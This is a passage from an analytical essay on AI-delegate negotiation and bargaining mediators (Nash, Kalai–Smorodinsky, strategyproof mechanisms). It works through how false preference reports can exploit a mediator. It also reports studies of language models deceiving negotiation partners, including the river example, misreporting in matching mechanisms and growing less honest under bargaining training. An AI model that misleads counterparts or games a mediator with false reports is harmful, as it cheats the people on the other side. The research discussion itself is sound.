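The folding bike works the same way if we again assume that the seller would accept $30 and the buyer would pay $80. Equal weights give a price of $55, while a weight of 2/3 for the seller gives about $63. We can also work backwards from the prices in the actual market. The Opus agent's $65 corresponds to a seller's weight of 0.70, and the Haiku agent's $38 to a weight of 0.16.

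In the barter example, the weights have a less regular effect because the goods cannot be divided. If Bill has a weight of 2/3, he keeps the ball, and the gains are 14 for Bill and 4 for Jack. If Jack has that weight instead, a coin toss decides who gets the knife, and the expected gains are 9 for Bill and 6 for Jack.

Equal strength in Nash's theory thus means equal exponents. Nobody can calculate the exponents from the feasible set, the disagreement point or the delegates' reports, so somebody has to choose them. Adopting the symmetry axiom means choosing ½ for both. Kalai and Smorodinsky use the same axiom, so the objection also applies to their formula. Without symmetry, the designer of a similar rule could aim to give one party twice as large a fraction of its largest possible gain as the other party gets of its own.

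A bargaining weight can represent patience, as in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. When offers follow each other quickly in that model, a party that discounts the future at half the other's rate gets 2/3 of a divisible unit. A weight can also represent a number of people. If three people use the ordinary Nash formula and two of them have identical interests, the gain of those two appears twice in the product, so their side has the same influence as a single party with a weight of 2/3.

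### A prediction or an arbitrator's rule

The meaning of equal weights depends on how we read the formula. If it predicts what two bargainers will agree to, the axiom assumes they are equally strong. When one of them has a much better delegate, the prediction is wrong, and unequal weights would fit better. If the formula is an arbitrator's rule, the axiom imposes equality. An arbitrator who uses it disregards the parties' strength and so makes no claim about it.

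Some economists doubt that Nash's axioms suit an arbitrator. *Fair Bargains* quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who complained that people misunderstand Nash's motives when they treat the axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. The paper agrees with Binmore about the axioms, mainly because it finds it hard to see independence of irrelevant alternatives as a requirement of fairness. But it argues that there are still strong reasons to consider Nash's solution fair.

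Symmetry is easier to defend as a requirement on an arbitrator. *Maximal symmetry and the Nash solution* (Mariotti, 1999) derives the Nash solution using a stronger symmetry axiom that replaces both independence and the original symmetry axiom. The stronger axiom expresses the idea that a fair arbitrator should treat symmetric alternatives the same way as far as feasibility allows.

Advocates of the mediator sometimes rely on both readings at once. One argument is that the mediator gives the parties the bargain two equally skilled people would reach. But the actual parties have unequal delegates, so advocates need to explain why that bargain should matter to them.

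Social contract theories, which justify political rules by asking what idealised people would agree to, face a similar objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* recounts the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind actual people. Contract theorists usually reply that it isn't meant to bind anyone, only to help show what people have reason to accept. An advocate of the mediator who gives the same reply still has to explain why a seller with an excellent delegate has reason to accept the price that equally strong negotiators would have agreed on.

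### Does rationality require symmetry?

If rationality required symmetry, the seller would have a reason not to hold out for more, because doing so would be a mistake. Harsanyi believed something close to this. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling quotes him as saying that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to make larger concessions than he would make himself under similar conditions.

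Harsanyi also gave a more detailed argument, which derived Nash's solution from an older model by the economist Frederik Zeuthen, as Innocenti (2008) recounts in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*. In that model, each side works out the highest risk of breakdown it would take rather than accept the other's proposal, and the side with the lower limit concedes next.

Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and A demands $80 while B demands $50. If A gives in, A gets $50 instead of $80, so A should be willing to run a risk of no deal of up to 30/80, or 37.5%. If B gives in, B gets $20 instead of $50, so B's limit is 30/50, or 60%. A's limit is lower, so A has to concede. In general, the side whose proposal has the smaller product of gains concedes. Here A's proposal has a product of 80 × 20 = 1,600, and B's has a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500. The concessions continue until they reach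 the Nash solution.

This apparent derivation of equality from self-interest assumes that both sides follow the same rule. If A's delegate instead concedes only when its limit is less than half of B's, it stands firm at 37.5% against 60%, and B has to concede or risk a breakdown.

Schelling argued against the idea that an unequal agreement must involve a mistake. He imagined that A and B have $100 to divide and readily agree that A will get $80 and B $20. B correctly expected A to insist on $80, A correctly expected B to settle for $20, and each knew what the other expected. We may wonder how they formed these expectations, but we cannot find an error in B's reasoning unless we have already made symmetry part of the definition of rationality.

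Schelling also considered a reply. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 in whole cents so that both people get something, and two people would be very unlikely to expect the same one without some clue. An equal split is an excellent clue, and in a game with no details except its numbers it may be the only one. But real situations contain others, such as a notice on a blackboard or a report of how two other people divided their money. People are surprisingly good at using such clues. When Schelling asked people to choose the same positive number without communicating, 40% of them chose the same one. He also noted that even mathematical symmetry can suggest more than one outcome, because mathematicians had proposed conflicting solutions. How often people settle on an equal split is therefore an empirical question.

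I find this a convincing reply to Harsanyi. Something similar happened in the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, where two copies of Grok 4.7 knew each other's valuations and the one that spoke first still took more than 80% of the gains. The order of speaking, which Nash's model leaves out, mattered more than the negotiators being equal.

Schelling's argument is much weaker against a mediator. His players need a clue because nobody has told them what to expect, whereas parties using a mediator can learn this from its published formula. A formula that always gave A 80% would settle their expectations equally well, so the argument gives no reason to prefer equal weights, though it also gives no reason to call them irrational.

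A related criticism comes from debates about contractarianism, which tries to derive principles of justice from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sugden and others hold that bargaining problems have no determinate solution without unrealistic or controversial assumptions. On this view, symmetry is a substantive constraint that needs its own defence.

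In a simple bargaining game, two people each write down how much of a pot of money they want. They get what they asked for if the pot can cover both demands, and nothing otherwise. If one demands 80%, the other can do no better than to demand 20%, and vice versa. The same holds for 50% and 50%, and for every other exact division, so two rational people with correct expectations about each other could end up at any of them.

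Models that describe the bargaining process in more detail can produce a single answer, but whether that answer is an equal split depends on what they assume about the two sides. In Rasmusen's model, each side chooses how tough to be, at the risk of a breakdown. The side with the larger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough, which leads to an equal split. When Rasmusen gives the two sides different bargaining strengths, the split becomes unequal. The split is also unequal in Rubinstein's model when one side is more patient.

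Contractarians can still try to derive symmetry without a moral premise. Suppose the procedure puts no limits on the parties, so they have no deadline, no fixed order of offers and nothing to lose by talking longer. A rational person will then settle only when convinced that holding out would gain nothing. If two people alike in every relevant way are about to settle on 80% and 20%, the one getting 20% must believe that the other will never accept less than 80%. That belief has no basis, because anything that enables the other to hold out for 80% would enable this person to do the same. Both have good grounds to stop only at an equal split.

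This argument doesn't rely on fairness, so if it works, symmetry need not be a moral assumption. Its weak point is the condition that the people are alike in every relevant way. The notice on Schelling's blackboard could give someone a reason to expect 20% even if the two people had identical abilities, so the argument has to exclude such clues. It also doesn't explain how the two people would come to share an expectation. A more basic difficulty for AI delegates is that two people are not alike if one has a strong negotiator and the other a weak one, and the weaker side may be unable to hold out for as much.

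### Imposing equality openly

The critics seem to be right that rationality alone does not lead parties with unequal delegates to equal weights, but a mediator that works as an arbitrator doesn't need it to. Elections give each citizen one vote without assuming that all citizens are equally persuasive. Similarly, the people who set up a mediator can give each party the same exponent because they have decided that negotiating skill should not affect the result. To answer the objection, they have to defend that decision openly, which should not be hard. A better delegate gives the bike's seller no better claim to the buyer's money. Someone who paid extra for the delegate may disagree, but skill at haggling mostly moves money from one side to the other.

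Schelling compares perfectly symmetric bargaining to a foot race in which all the runners are equally fast and know it. Every race would end in a tie, so nobody would have a reason to run. He meant this as a criticism of symmetry in a theory of how people bargain. For a mediator, that outcome is close to the goal, because people would no longer have a reason to pay for a more skilful negotiator.

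Equal exponents do not settle who counts as a party, though. Suppose that the bike's seller registers a spouse as a second seller with the same preferences. At a price of p, a Nash mediator for three parties maximises

(p − 30)² × (80 − p),

and the price rises from $55 to about $63. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula does not have this problem. A copy of an existing party does not change the smallest of the fractions, so the price stays at $55. A Nash mediator therefore needs a rule about who can register. The rule should not simply ban extra parties, because two tenants who negotiate with one landlord may have a good case for counting as two.

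It is harder to explain why someone with a strong delegate would use the mediator at all. A law or a platform's terms might require it. Someone might also agree to use it before knowing which side will have the better delegate. New models appear so often that an advantage today may not last until the next dispute.

If the stronger side can refuse the mediator, it has to benefit from accepting. Suppose that haggling achieves a fraction e of the possible gains and the stronger side takes a share s of that fraction. If the gains are divisible and both sides value them linearly, the stronger side gets s × e of the possible gains from haggling and ½ from a symmetric mediator. It should prefer the mediator only if s × e is less than ½.

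In the chip-trading games described earlier, no type of player averaged more than 80% of the possible gains. If e is 0.8, the stronger side should accept the mediator when its share of the haggled gains is below 62.5%. GPT-5 took about 60% in its price negotiations with business students, so the person it represented would do slightly better with the mediator, getting 50% of the possible gains instead of 48%. With a delegate that could take 70%, the same person would get 56% from haggling and should refuse. These figures come from different games, so they only illustrate the trade-off.

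A mediator with unequal weights could persuade that person to return. Haggling gives the two sides 56% and 24% of the possible gains and wastes the other 20%, so both would prefer a mediator that gave the stronger side any weight between 0.56 and 0.76. But this would build the better delegate's advantage into the formula, and the delegates would still have to haggle over the exact weight. If the weights stay equal and participation is voluntary, the mediator will mostly attract people whose delegates are fairly evenly matched.

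## The objection that misreported preferences bring skill back

The bargainers in Nash's model are fully informed, so a false claim would not fool them, but a mediator has to take each delegate's report at face value. So far, Bill's and Jack's delegates have both told the truth. If one of them can get a better agreement by sending false numbers, choosing those numbers well takes skill, and the person with the more capable delegate may again have an advantage.

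### Jack's knife

With honest reports, the Nash solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, and Bill gets Jack's knife. Suppose Jack's delegate claims the knife is worth 7 to Jack, when its true value to him is 2, and reports the other eight goods truthfully.

The claim changes the order in which goods go to Bill. The knife's utility to Bill, divided by its reported utility to Jack, falls from 3 to 6/7, which is lower than for any other good except the book. The mediator therefore leaves the knife with Jack and looks for the best trade without it. Swapping the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen and toy gives Bill a gain of 6 and Jack a gain of 7, with a product of 42. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 8 and 6 and the product rises to 48. If he keeps the bat as well, the gains are 10 and 4 and the product falls to 40. The mediator therefore chooses the trade that gives Bill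 8 and Jack 6. These are also the true gains, because the knife isn't traded.

The lie raises Jack's gain from 5 to 6 and cuts Bill's from 12 to 8. It also makes the agreement slightly inefficient. If Bill gave up the ball after all and a coin toss decided whether he got the knife, he would gain 9 and Jack would still gain 6.

Jack's delegate does not need to choose 7 carefully. If Bill reports honestly, every claim above 4.5 has the same effect as 7, and every claim above 2⅓ benefits Jack.

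The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution responds differently. This table gives the true gains under both formulas for four reports about the knife.

| Reported value of the knife | Nash: Bill, Jack | Kalai–Smorodinsky: Bill, Jack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 12, 5 | 11.17, 5.28 |
| 2.2 | 12, 5 | 10.90, 5.37 |
| 5 | 8, 6 | 9.05, 5.65 |
| 7 | 8, 6 | 8.71, 5.29 |

Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Jack can gain by lying. If he claims 7, he gains almost nothing and Bill loses about 2.5, but if he claims 5, he gains considerably more.

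This happens because of how the mediator balances the two fractions. Claiming that the knife is worth 7 lowers Bill's aspiration payoff from 18 to 14, so Bill needs a smaller gain to reach any given fraction of it, which helps Jack. But the trade with gains of 8 and 6 still gives Bill only 57% of his aspiration payoff and Jack 71%, so the mediator has to shift something to Bill. It chooses whatever has the smallest reported loss to Jack for each unit Bill gains. With the knife at 7, that is a chance of keeping the bat, which really is worth 2 to Jack. With the knife at 5, it is a 17% chance of getting the knife. The mediator then counts giving up the knife as a loss of 5 to Jack, when he actually loses 2.

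In the second row, a small exaggeration has no effect on the Nash solution, but it benefits the exaggerating party under Kalai–Smorodinsky. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes a similar weakness in an egalitarian rule for dividing goods. Under that rule, a party gains by slightly overstating the value of the goods that go to others and slightly understating the value of the goods it receives. Hagglers do the same when they play up their own concessions and play down what they get in return, so this tactic can still work when parties submit sealed reports instead of talking.

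### Forcing a particular deal

Jack's delegate can do much better by lying about several goods at once. Armstrong (2013) proved in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that a party who knows the other's preferences can make either formula select any outcome that both parties prefer to disagreement.

The proof is that the liar can pick a favourite among those outcomes, O, and report that every other deal the other party would accept is worse than disagreement. The mediator excludes those deals, which leaves only O. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution might still mix O with one of the other deals, but the liar can prevent that by reporting utilities for them so low that even a small chance of one would outweigh the benefit of O.

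Lying takes an extra step under Kalai–Smorodinsky, because the lie can change the parties' largest possible gains and therefore the fraction of those gains that each party gets. Armstrong measures the largest gains over all outcomes, including ones that the other party would refuse. The liar can therefore keep its own maximum fixed by assigning it to an outcome that the other party hates, which the mediator can never select. It then adjusts the reported value of O until O gives both parties the same fraction. Aspiration payoffs exclude such outcomes, so the value the liar assigns to one doesn't affect them, but the liar still has to make the fractions match.

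In the barter example, leaving lotteries aside, the best deal for Jack that Bill would accept is to trade only Jack's pen for Bill's book, whip, ball and bat. Bill gains 2 and Jack gains 8. Jack can get this deal under both formulas by reporting the following preferences.

| Good | True utility to Jack | Reported utility |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 1 |
| Whip | 2 | 1 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 |
| Bat | 2 | 1 |
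| Box | 1 | 0 |
| Pen | 1 | 3.2 |
| Toy | 1 | 50 |
| Knife | 2 | 50 |
| Hat | 2 | 50 |

The three values of 50 ensure that Jack keeps the toy, knife and hat, and the zero leaves the box with Bill. According to this report, Jack receives goods worth 4 and gives up a pen worth 3.2, so he gains only 0.8. The mediator can't give Bill much more, because Jack would appear to lose from the trade if Bill kept even one of the four goods.

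The Nash solution selects this trade for any reported pen value between 3 and 3⅓, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects it only at exactly 3.2. At that value, Bill's aspiration payoff is 3.6 and Jack's appears to be 1.44, so gains of 2 and 0.8 give each of them 5/9 of his aspiration payoff. The misreport must therefore be more precise under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but a delegate that knows the formula can calculate the right number.

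In a follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extended the argument to any bargaining formula that depends only on the two utility functions and the disagreement point. If the other party is honest and its preferences are known, a liar can consider every outcome that the formula would select for some possible partner, choose its favourite, and claim the preferences that would produce it. Replacing Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky with another formula of this kind may change the available outcomes, but the liar can still choose among them.

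### What the liar has to know

To design these reports, Jack's delegate needs to know what Bill wants. The folding bike example shows what this knowledge is worth. As before, the seller would accept $30 and each party values every dollar equally, so both formulas set the price halfway between the two delegates' reported limits. If the buyer's true limit is $80 and the seller's delegate knows it, the delegate can claim a limit of $79 and sell the bike for $79.50, but claiming $81 would lose the sale.

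Now suppose the seller's delegate knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $30 and $120, while the buyer's delegate always reports honestly. If the seller's delegate claims a limit of r, the chance of a sale is (120 − r)/90. The seller's average gain when there is a sale works out at 3r/4. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of

r(120 − r)/120,

which is largest when r is 60.

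| What the seller's delegate does | Seller's expected gain | Chance of losing the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the true limit of $30 | $22.50 | 0 |
| Claims a limit of $60 | $30 | 1/3 |
| Learns the buyer's limit and claims just under it | Almost $45 | 0 |

Lying earns the seller more on average, even without precise knowledge of the buyer. But it prevents a third of the sales, all of which would have benefited both people. Learning the buyer's exact limit earns the seller almost $15 more and allows those sales to go through, though the buyer then gains almost nothing from them.

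Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a misreport safe if it never hurts the liar, whatever the others report. The seller's false claim of a $60 limit is not safe, because it could lose a sale to a buyer with a limit of $50 who would have bought the bike if the seller had been honest. A very cautious person would tell only safe lies. Hartman and colleagues therefore measure how well a mechanism resists lying by the number of other reports a party must know before a profitable lie becomes safe. In one auction, where the winner pays a weighted average of the two highest bids, a bidder has to know every other bid, which is a serious obstacle when there are 50 bidders. In a negotiation between two people, there is only one other report to learn, so this protection is weak.

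Older procedures have the same problem. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) discusses Adjusted Winner, a method for dividing goods between two people who each report how much they value each good. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor showed that a party with full information about an honest opponent's valuations can trick the referee. The paper treats getting partial information as spying and examines how much a given amount of it would be worth.

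Armstrong's result also assumes that the liar can report any utilities. Bill's and Jack's delegates report one number for each good, and the mediator adds the numbers up. Jack's delegate therefore cannot lower the reported value of one trade without affecting others that involve the same goods. This restriction did not protect Bill, but a tighter one might. For example, the mediator could reject a report in which a hat is worth 50 times as much as a book. It would then need an independent standard for what is plausible, and it would sometimes reject accurate reports from people with unusual tastes.

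The liar also needs the other side to be honest. Suppose Jack's delegate reports that Jack would accept nothing except the four goods for his pen, while Bill's delegate reports that Bill would accept nothing except the pen, toy and knife for his book and whip. No trade satisfies both reports, so the men keep what they have. Armstrong points out that two such liars normally end up at the disagreement point, unless one outcome is best for both. More cautious delegates might avoid this by anticipating each other's lies.

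### How much a lie can take

With two parties, a liar facing an honest opponent can at most double its true gain under either formula. For the Nash solution, this follows from a step in Nash's proof. If gains are rescaled so that the honest solution is (1, 1), no feasible pair of gains adds up to more than 2, so neither party could get more than 2 from a deal the other would accept. For Kalai–Smorodinsky, a coin toss between each party's favourite acceptable deal would give each party at least half of its aspiration payoff on average, and the formula never gives either party less than that half. Jack's gain under Nash rose from 5 to 8, an increase of 60%.

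The honest party has no similar protection. Bill's gain fell from 12 to 2, and a harsher report could have left him with almost nothing.

Bill was so exposed because Jack's delegate could rule out trades by reporting that they would leave Jack worse off than no deal. In some settings nobody can do this. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) study voters who divide a budget among projects. A voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects the voter approves of, so it can't fall below zero. They prove that under the Nash product, a voter who misreports can at most double their utility, however many voters there are. If parties could veto divisions, the limit would grow with the number of parties. For example, if n people have to divide a prize, one of them could claim to need nearly all of it and receive almost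 n times an honest share.

Aziz and colleagues also compared several rules in simulated elections. Under the Nash product, some voter could profit from lying in almost every election, but the gains were never substantial. The egalitarian rule, which gives priority to whoever has the lowest utility, was more exploitable. The most a voter can gain by lying under this rule grows in proportion to the number of projects. Because every voter's largest possible utility in this model is 1, the egalitarian rule chooses the same outcomes as the lexicographic version of Kalai–Smorodinsky.

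One of their examples has seven voters and three projects. Two voters approve only A, three approve A and B, one approves B and C, and one approves only C. The egalitarian rule divides the budget equally between A and C, so the voter who approves B and C gets a utility of ½. If that voter hides their approval of C, they appear to get nothing from this split, so the rule instead gives each project a third of the budget, and the voter's true utility rises to ⅔.

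The Nash product also limits the harm to honest people when nobody can veto an outcome. In *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) study how n people divide a cake, meaning any divisible resource whose parts people may value differently. Maximizing the Nash product gives each person a share worth at least 1/n of the whole cake by that person's own report. When two people divide the cake, an honest one therefore gets at least half its value, whatever the other claims. Bei and colleagues prove that lying can at most double a person's utility here too.

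Misreporting is therefore a moderate problem in some kinds of dispute and a severe one in others. If a court will split an estate whether or not the two heirs agree, neither heir can threaten to walk away, so a Nash mediator would protect an honest heir fairly well. A buyer and a seller can both walk away, so an honest one could lose almost all of the gain they would have made from the deal.

### The fixed-pie lie

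In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson worked out how to lie in a negotiation while appearing fair. They assumed that people accept a deal if it seems to be efficient and to satisfy maximin, a fairness rule that makes the smaller of the two payoffs as large as possible. Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas, maximin compares the two payoffs directly.

In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She values an apple at $10 and does not want oranges. If both are honest, maximin gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets $20. If she claims to like all the fruit equally, she can propose taking the apples and leaving him the oranges. Each then seems to get $15, but she really gets $30.

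This lie would also work on a Kalai–Smorodinsky mediator. The whole basket is worth $30 to each of them, so equal fractions mean equal dollar amounts, and honest reports again give each $20. She would only have to claim a very slight preference for apples for the mediator to give them to her. Under the Nash formula she has no reason to lie, because the product of their gains is largest when she gets all three apples, so an honest report already earns her $30.

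Gratch and colleagues call the general strategy of pretending to have exactly the same priorities as the other side the fixed-pie lie. The name comes from a common bias, the assumption that whatever one side wins, the other must lose. Someone who already expects the other side to want the same things will find the lie easy to believe.

They tested the lie on every possible negotiation in which each side ranks five issues and gets from 1 to 5 points for them. Each side has 120 possible rankings, which makes 14,400 pairs. When the two sides could divide each issue continuously, the lie benefited the liar except when the two rankings were already the same. When each issue had to go entirely to one side, the lie sometimes made no difference but never hurt the liar.

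For example, suppose five divisible issues are worth a total of 15 points to each side, and the two sides rank them in exactly opposite orders. If both report honestly, each gets 10.5 points. If one side tells the fixed-pie lie, it can get 12.75, while the other gets 7.5, half of its total. Because every side's total is 15, maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky select the same payoffs when the issues are divisible, so the results for those cases also apply to a Kalai–Smorodinsky mediator.

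The liar knew the other side's ranking in all of these cases. In a separate simulation, it had to learn the ranking by asking up to ten questions, and reveal something about itself after each answer. The fixed-pie lie did best once the questions had revealed the full ranking. When they had revealed only part of it, honesty sometimes worked better, because an early lie could commit the liar to priorities that turned out to be unhelpful.

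Gratch and colleagues also tested how people would react to such a lie. They asked 75 people online to imagine themselves in a negotiation over a basket of fruit and showed them a dialogue that ended in an offer. The offer was the same for everyone, but the opponent had told the fixed-pie lie in one version, described its preferences honestly in another, and revealed nothing in a third.

| Opponent | Accepted the offer | Fairness (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
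|---|---|---|---|
| Told the fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Was honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 |
| Revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 |

The differences in acceptance and fairness between the liar and the honest opponent were statistically significant. The difference in satisfaction was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and participants trusted the two about equally. The study was small and the negotiation was imaginary, but the result makes sense, because people who heard the truth could see that their opponent was taking most of the benefit. Like the people with weaker agents in Project Deal, victims of a false report to a mediator may not realise they have anything to complain about.

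Language models can use a similar trick. In an example in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), two countries negotiate over a shared river. The researchers instructed the model acting for Country A to deceive. Country A cared mostly about irrigation, but the model convinced Country B that A's central issue was hydropower, which was B's own top priority. A ended up with the higher utility. Because the model phrased its claims cautiously, it scored only 0.35 on a general rating of deceptiveness, but it scored 0.72 on a measure of how badly it had misled B.

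### Which abilities pay now

A delegate that wants to exploit a mediator has to estimate what the other side will report, then find the false report that gets the most for the person it represents. Language models currently seem better at making that estimate than at using it in conversation. In their simulated car sales, Cosentino and colleagues tried to help the agents by making each one name something to concede and something to demand before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

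A mediator makes the second task easier. A negotiator has to plan over many turns and predict how the other side will react, whereas the mediator responds according to a published formula. The delegate can run that formula on thousands of possible reports before it sends one. Ordinary software can do this search, so which delegate does better may depend more on how well each one models the other side. A delegate with records of someone's past purchases could then beat a more intelligent delegate without them.

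There is some evidence that language models misreport their preferences when a mechanism rewards it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had models submit preferences to several procedures that match participants with partners, including the Boston mechanism. That mechanism gives priority to people who rank an option first, so an honest but overambitious first choice can lead to a worse match. When the models had full information about preferences and the number of places, some misreported, and more of them got a better match than a worse one as a result. It is unclear from the study whether the models whose misreports backfired had misunderstood the rules or reasoned too cleverly about them.

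A delegate's willingness to lie matters as well as its ability. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development) reports that machines are often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) finds that training language models to get better bargaining results makes them stronger negotiators but less honest. Even a delegate that follows professional norms might not refuse to misreport preferences. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association's code of conduct forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts, and a false utility function is a statement about value. If false reports improve a party's outcome, a person with an honest delegate could lose to someone whose delegate is no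 more capable but more willing to lie.

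## The reply that mechanisms can make honesty pay

Jack's delegate lied about the knife because the lie got Jack a better deal. Economists usually respond to this kind of problem by changing the rule so that lying doesn't help. A mechanism is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Under such a mechanism, a delegate has no reason to spy on the other side or to search through thousands of false reports.

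Armstrong's theorem shows that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula is strategyproof, so the mediator would have to give something up to become so. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* points to a broader obstacle, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If there are at least three alternatives and people may rank them in any way, no reasonable rule is strategyproof unless it lets one person dictate the result. There are ways around the theorem, but each has drawbacks.

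### Tossing a coin or withholding goods

One way is to choose the dictator at random. Suppose a court has to divide Bill and Jack's nine goods as a joint estate, so neither man owns any of them yet or can block the division. The court tosses a coin and the winner chooses the division, which in practice means he takes everything. Neither man can gain by lying about what he wants, because the court carries out the winner's report and ignores the loser's.

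All nine goods together are worth 34 to Bill and 16 to Jack, so the coin toss gives them 17 and 8 on average. If both reported honestly, the Nash solution would give Bill the pen, toy, knife and box, worth 24 to him, and Jack the other five goods, worth 11 to him. Each man gets more than a quarter less from the coin toss, because it ignores the differences in their tastes. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) discusses how parties do at least as well on average under these bargaining solutions as under a random dictator.

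A random dictator also leaves the loser with whatever the winner prefers. *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators* compares the minimum that procedures guarantee. With two people and six outcomes, a random dictator guarantees each person only an even chance of getting their best or their worst outcome. If each person strikes out two outcomes and a coin toss decides between the remaining two, each can guarantee themselves at least an even chance of their third or fourth choice. But a person who expects the other to strike out a bad outcome can use that strike on another, so someone who guesses well again has an advantage.

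Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, stay closer to the Nash solution. Their partial allocation mechanism first computes that solution from the reports, then gives each party only a fraction of its share. Party i keeps the fraction

fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities with i present) / (product of the others' utilities if i were absent).

The more a party's presence reduces what the others get, the less of its own share it keeps. Jack gets 11 with Bill present and would get all 16 without him, so Bill keeps 11/16 of his share, or 16.5. Jack likewise keeps 24/34 of his, or about 7.8. If the goods cannot be split, the mediator can give each man his whole share with a probability equal to the fraction he would have kept, and nothing otherwise.

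To see why honesty is optimal, multiply Bill's fraction by the true value of his share:

Bill's final utility = (Bill's utility × Jack's utility) / 16.

Bill's report cannot change the 16. The numerator is the Nash product, and the mediator chooses the division that maximises the product of the reported utilities. If Bill reports his true utilities, the mediator therefore maximises his final result. This holds even if Jack lies, since the argument takes Jack's report as given.

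Cole and colleagues prove that each party keeps at least half of its Nash share with two equally weighted parties, and at least 1/e of it (about 37%) with any number of them. They also prove that no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee every party more than three quarters of its Nash share when there are two parties, and that this limit falls towards one half as the number of parties grows.

Bill and Jack, though, both did slightly better with the coin toss. With two parties, partial allocation gives each the same fraction of the whole estate's value, which is the product of the fractions they would get from the Nash solution. Here that is 24/34 × 11/16, or 48.5%, compared with 50% from the coin toss. If the men's tastes differed more, so that each got 80% from the Nash solution, partial allocation would give each of them 64%.

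The mediator can use whichever method gives more according to the reports, and honesty is still optimal. A liar gets either the coin toss or a partial allocation worth no more than the honest one, so lying can't beat an honest report, which gets the better of the coin toss and the honest partial allocation. In related work on maximising total welfare, Cole and colleagues combined a two-party version of partial allocation with a dictatorial rule and achieved at least two thirds of the best possible total.

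Withholding goods causes a practical problem, because somebody has to keep or destroy them. If Bill and Jack expect to divide the leftovers between themselves later, they again have a reason to lie, and the better negotiator may get more of what is left.

Both methods also assume that nobody can refuse the result. In the original barter problem, each man owned some of the goods and could walk away. If a coin toss made Bill the dictator, he would want the deal that Jack is barely willing to accept. If the mediator relied on Jack's report to find that deal, Jack would gain by overstating what he needs. Bill's delegate could instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Jack's delegate would then have no reason to lie, but Bill's would have to guess how little Jack would accept.

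A mediator can avoid this guessing by fixing the offer before it sees any reports. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) shows how much strategyproof mechanisms depend on such fixed offers. It considers mechanisms that divide all of a set of indivisible goods between two people with additive values. In every strategyproof mechanism of this kind, people pick their favourite bundle from a menu set in advance, and they can exchange certain bundles if they both want to.

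For the folding bike, the fixed offer would be a price. If the mediator announces $55 in advance, a seller who would accept $30 and a buyer who would pay $80 can both honestly say yes. But if the buyer's limit is $50, there is no sale, although a price of $40 would have suited both.

### Why some good sales must fail

Strategyproofness requires that honesty be a delegate's best policy whatever the other delegate reports. A weaker standard, incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be best on average when the other delegate is honest too.

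According to the revelation principle, a mediator can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, even one that involves bluffing, without giving either party a reason to lie. The mediator asks both parties for their true preferences, works out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain that anyone who gained by lying to this mediator would also have gained by lying to themselves in the original procedure, which contradicts the assumption that it was in equilibrium.

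This helps the case for a mediator. Both parties would get equally good strategic advice, since the mediator would work out strategy for both. But the mediator needs the probabilities of each party's possible preferences, and the guarantee of honesty depends on the parties agreeing on those probabilities.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and lists Roger Myerson among several economists who extended it independently in the late 1970s. Myerson applied it to bargaining in a 1979 paper. He identified the expected utilities that incentive-compatible mechanisms can achieve, then applied a generalised Nash solution to that smaller set. An arbitrator who follows this approach accepts some inefficiency from the start in return for honest reports. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984)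 develops a different generalisation of the Nash solution based on three axioms, one of which concerns random dictatorship.

How much efficiency must the arbitrator give up? Myerson and Satterthwaite answered this for the simplest kind of trade, in which one person may sell a single indivisible object to another. They assumed that:

- each person knows their own value for the object but not the other's;
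- the two values are independent, and each could fall anywhere in a certain range;
- the two ranges overlap, so it isn't obvious in advance whether a sale makes sense;
- both people are risk-neutral, and either can refuse to take part after learning their own value;
- nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible mechanism can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

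The idea of the proof is that honesty has to be paid for, and the sale doesn't produce enough money to pay for it.

1. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider mechanisms in which both people report honestly.
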